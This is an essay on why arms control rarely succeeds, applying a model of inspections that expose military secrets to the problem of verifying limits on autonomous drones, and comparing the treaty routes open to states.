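Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating, a common explanation for the failure of arms control, does not fully account for it, because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let its rival inspect it. They ask why states so often refuse.

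Their answer is that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles may also learn where its defences are weak. In their model, one state could arm in secret, while the other decides whether to honour a deal or to respond by attacking or arming itself. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky. But if they reveal too much, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The other state knows this and refuses inspections that would reveal that much.

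Sometimes a state can catch cheating with its own satellites and spies, and then no inspections are needed. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if:

least inspection needed to deter cheating ≤ most inspection that is still safe.

In the earlier example, inspections had to catch at least 60% of cheating. Without inspections, an arms race is worth −2 to each state. Suppose that what inspectors learn raises that value for their own side by 0.4 points for every ten percentage points of detection. At 50% detection, breaking the deal is worth −2 + 5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as keeping it. Above 50%, the inspecting state would do better by breaking the deal. The required 60% is over that limit, so no deal is possible.

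If inspections exposed fewer secrets and added only 0.25 points for each ten percentage points, the safe maximum would rise to 80%. Any level between 60% and 80% would then support a deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude from this logic that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) finds the same problem in three periods: monitoring that is thorough enough to verify compliance can also threaten a state's security. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq feared that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required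 inspectors. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that they could monitor from outside. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include intrusive inspections, once both sides judged the risk to their other secrets acceptable.

In the model, only one state might arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both might. The model leaves out other reasons talks fail, such as domestic politics or a leader who wants an arms race because he expects to win. It is most useful for explaining why two governments can't agree on a limit that would benefit both.

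### A drone with two settings

An autonomous drone is close to the worst case for this kind of inspection. A drone might have a camera, a radio and a small computer that recognises vehicles. In one setting, it sends a picture to its operator and waits for permission to attack. In the other, it attacks as soon as the picture matches a target profile, and only this setting makes it an autonomous weapon.

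Satellites cannot detect the setting, and inspectors cannot find it by counting the drones or taking one apart. They would have to examine the software. Because the army could load a different version after they left, even the minimum inspection would require frequent, unannounced visits or some way of checking every drone in the field.

Governments can safely allow very little inspection, because a rival that reads a drone's code to check whether it waits for permission may also learn how to hide from the drone or deceive it. A government could sincerely want a ban and still refuse to show a rival this code.

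*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of 24 military technologies. It examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspections must be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and they expose more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where arms control has almost always failed. Vaynman and Volpe place drones there, and expect military AI to join them because the signs of its purpose are "buried within the opaque source code".

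The study is about telling military technology from civilian technology. Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to check, because recognizing a drone as military doesn't show whether it is autonomous.

One partial solution is a treaty requiring every armed drone to have a working radio link through which a person can call off the attack. Investigators could notice a missing antenna in the wreckage, as Ukraine's specialists did with the drones in Zaporizhzhia. Finding an antenna would prove much less, since an operator might never use it. Armies that face jamming would also resist the rule.

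During a war, armies can inspect the enemy weapons they recover. But Ukraine could read the software of the Russian drones only because Russia had not encrypted it, and Russia can easily start doing so.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they own. A rule could forbid autonomous attacks in towns, for example, and investigators would examine strikes instead of code. They acknowledge that outsiders could then respond only after the damage was done. Autonomous weapons pose another difficulty, because a crater looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The easiest rules to check are those that apply regardless of how the target was chosen, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and humanitarian law already contains them.

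A military could keep tamper-proof records of who or what selected each target and show them to a neutral investigator after a suspicious strike. That would expose far less than giving the investigator access to all its code. But the state would have to cooperate when it had most to hide, and the United States has still not published its findings on the Minab school.

### Treaties that work without inspectors

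Supporters of a treaty can reply that humanitarian bans often work with very little checking. Members of the mine treaty report every year on their stocks and mine clearance, and campaigners compare the reports with other evidence. No inspectors routinely visit the members' depots, yet ICBL-CMC counts 94 members that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The laser protocol also works without inspections.

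These treaties work mainly by changing what governments and armies want. Many member states made it a crime to use or produce the banned weapon, so an officer who receives an illegal order has his own reasons to refuse it. Armies drop the weapon from their training manuals, and companies and banks avoid it. In the example above, these pressures make arming less attractive until a state no longer benefits from cheating, and a state that doesn't want to cheat needs little inspection.

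This reply is correct about many countries, and it does not contradict Coe and Vaynman. Their theory is about rivals who each hold back only if the other does, whereas the mine treaty bans members from laying mines even if their enemies do. The governments that joined had mostly decided that they could do without mines. Those that thought they needed them, such as India and Pakistan, stayed out.

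Stigma would probably limit autonomous weapons less than it limits mines, because it depends on people knowing who used the weapon, and a mine leaves better evidence than a software setting. Destroying stocks also makes a ban on mines last longer, because a government that changes its mind has to buy or build new ones, as Poland and Finland each had to start doing. An army that had given up autonomy could restore it quickly with a software update.

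The best candidate for this kind of ban may therefore be a weapon built to target people. Its purpose is easy to explain to the public, and companies would not want to be associated with it. Software trained to find human bodies also differs from software trained to find radars, although someone would have to examine it to tell which it was. These features give the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people an advantage over a broader rule about human control, which any army can claim to follow.

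### The routes that remain

| Route | Governments it could bind | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| CCW talks until 2028 | Any of the 128 parties that accepts a protocol, potentially including the United States, Russia and China | Any weapon that a single party insists on protecting; use by police |
| General Assembly process | Any UN member that ratifies the result | The weapons of states that refuse to join, probably including Russia and the United States |
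| Separate treaty among willing states | Its members, probably including Austria and many states without major weapons programmes | The same major arsenals, and possibly those of close American allies |
| Agreements between major powers | The two or three governments that make them | Everyone else's weapons, and most uses against weaker enemies |

The CCW is the only existing forum that could bring most of the major military powers into one treaty, but its new mandate to "elaborate" an instrument does not promise a treaty. Resistance extends beyond Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.

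Judging by the laser protocol, states might still agree to ban weapons that nobody can stop or predict. Such a ban would require the major powers to give up little, and China has already proposed something like it. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines are a more ambitious model. India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States all accepted them but stayed out of the complete ban. A modest CCW protocol could similarly bind countries that would never join a stricter treaty, so supporters could pursue both.

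The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, and every UN member can take part. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the chance to discuss subjects there that the CCW largely leaves out, such as police use and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. But most still preferred the CCW in 2025, and not all of the 163 states that supported the October 2026 resolution would join a treaty.

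Two earlier treaties that went through the UN General Assembly drew different levels of support from major powers. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States have not. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty restricting autonomous weapons might attract some of the countries that build them, but one banning them all would probably attract very few.

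Campaigners are now asking governments to take the issue outside the CCW, though not always to the same forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged states to go "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" like those on mines and cluster munitions.

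Campaigners called for an outside process after the CCW's previous review conference failed in 2021, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. Five years later, no government has taken the role that Canada and Norway played. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, expects the decision on an outside process to depend on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce anything meaningful. If he is right, the CCW's weak mandate has also delayed that process.

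A separate treaty could move quickly and include the ban on targeting people that the CCW is unlikely to accept. The main difficulty would be persuading countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany to join. Britain and Japan are members of both treaties negotiated outside the CCW, and Britain's reversal in Dublin shows that a reluctant ally can change its mind once negotiations are moving. But those allies were giving up old weapons, and their armies are only beginning to buy autonomous drones.

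Such a treaty could still influence countries that don't join it. Members could refuse to buy, finance or host the banned weapons, which would matter to exporters such as Israel and Türkiye. It would do much less to stop an army at war from using weapons its own country makes. Russia, for example, never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and has used its own in Ukraine.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Each could see when the other's ships came too close, so neither had to open its bases to inspectors. A similar agreement between major powers could keep armed drones away from a rival's ships, or require a way to recall a swarm during a crisis. Both sides would benefit even if they distrusted each other, because neither wants a malfunction to start a war.

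The understanding that Xi and Trump reached in Shenzhen could become an agreement of this kind if the two governments wrote it down and defined its terms. It would address their fear of losing control, but it would probably not protect a soldier or civilian whom a drone selects as a target in a war that neither country is fighting.
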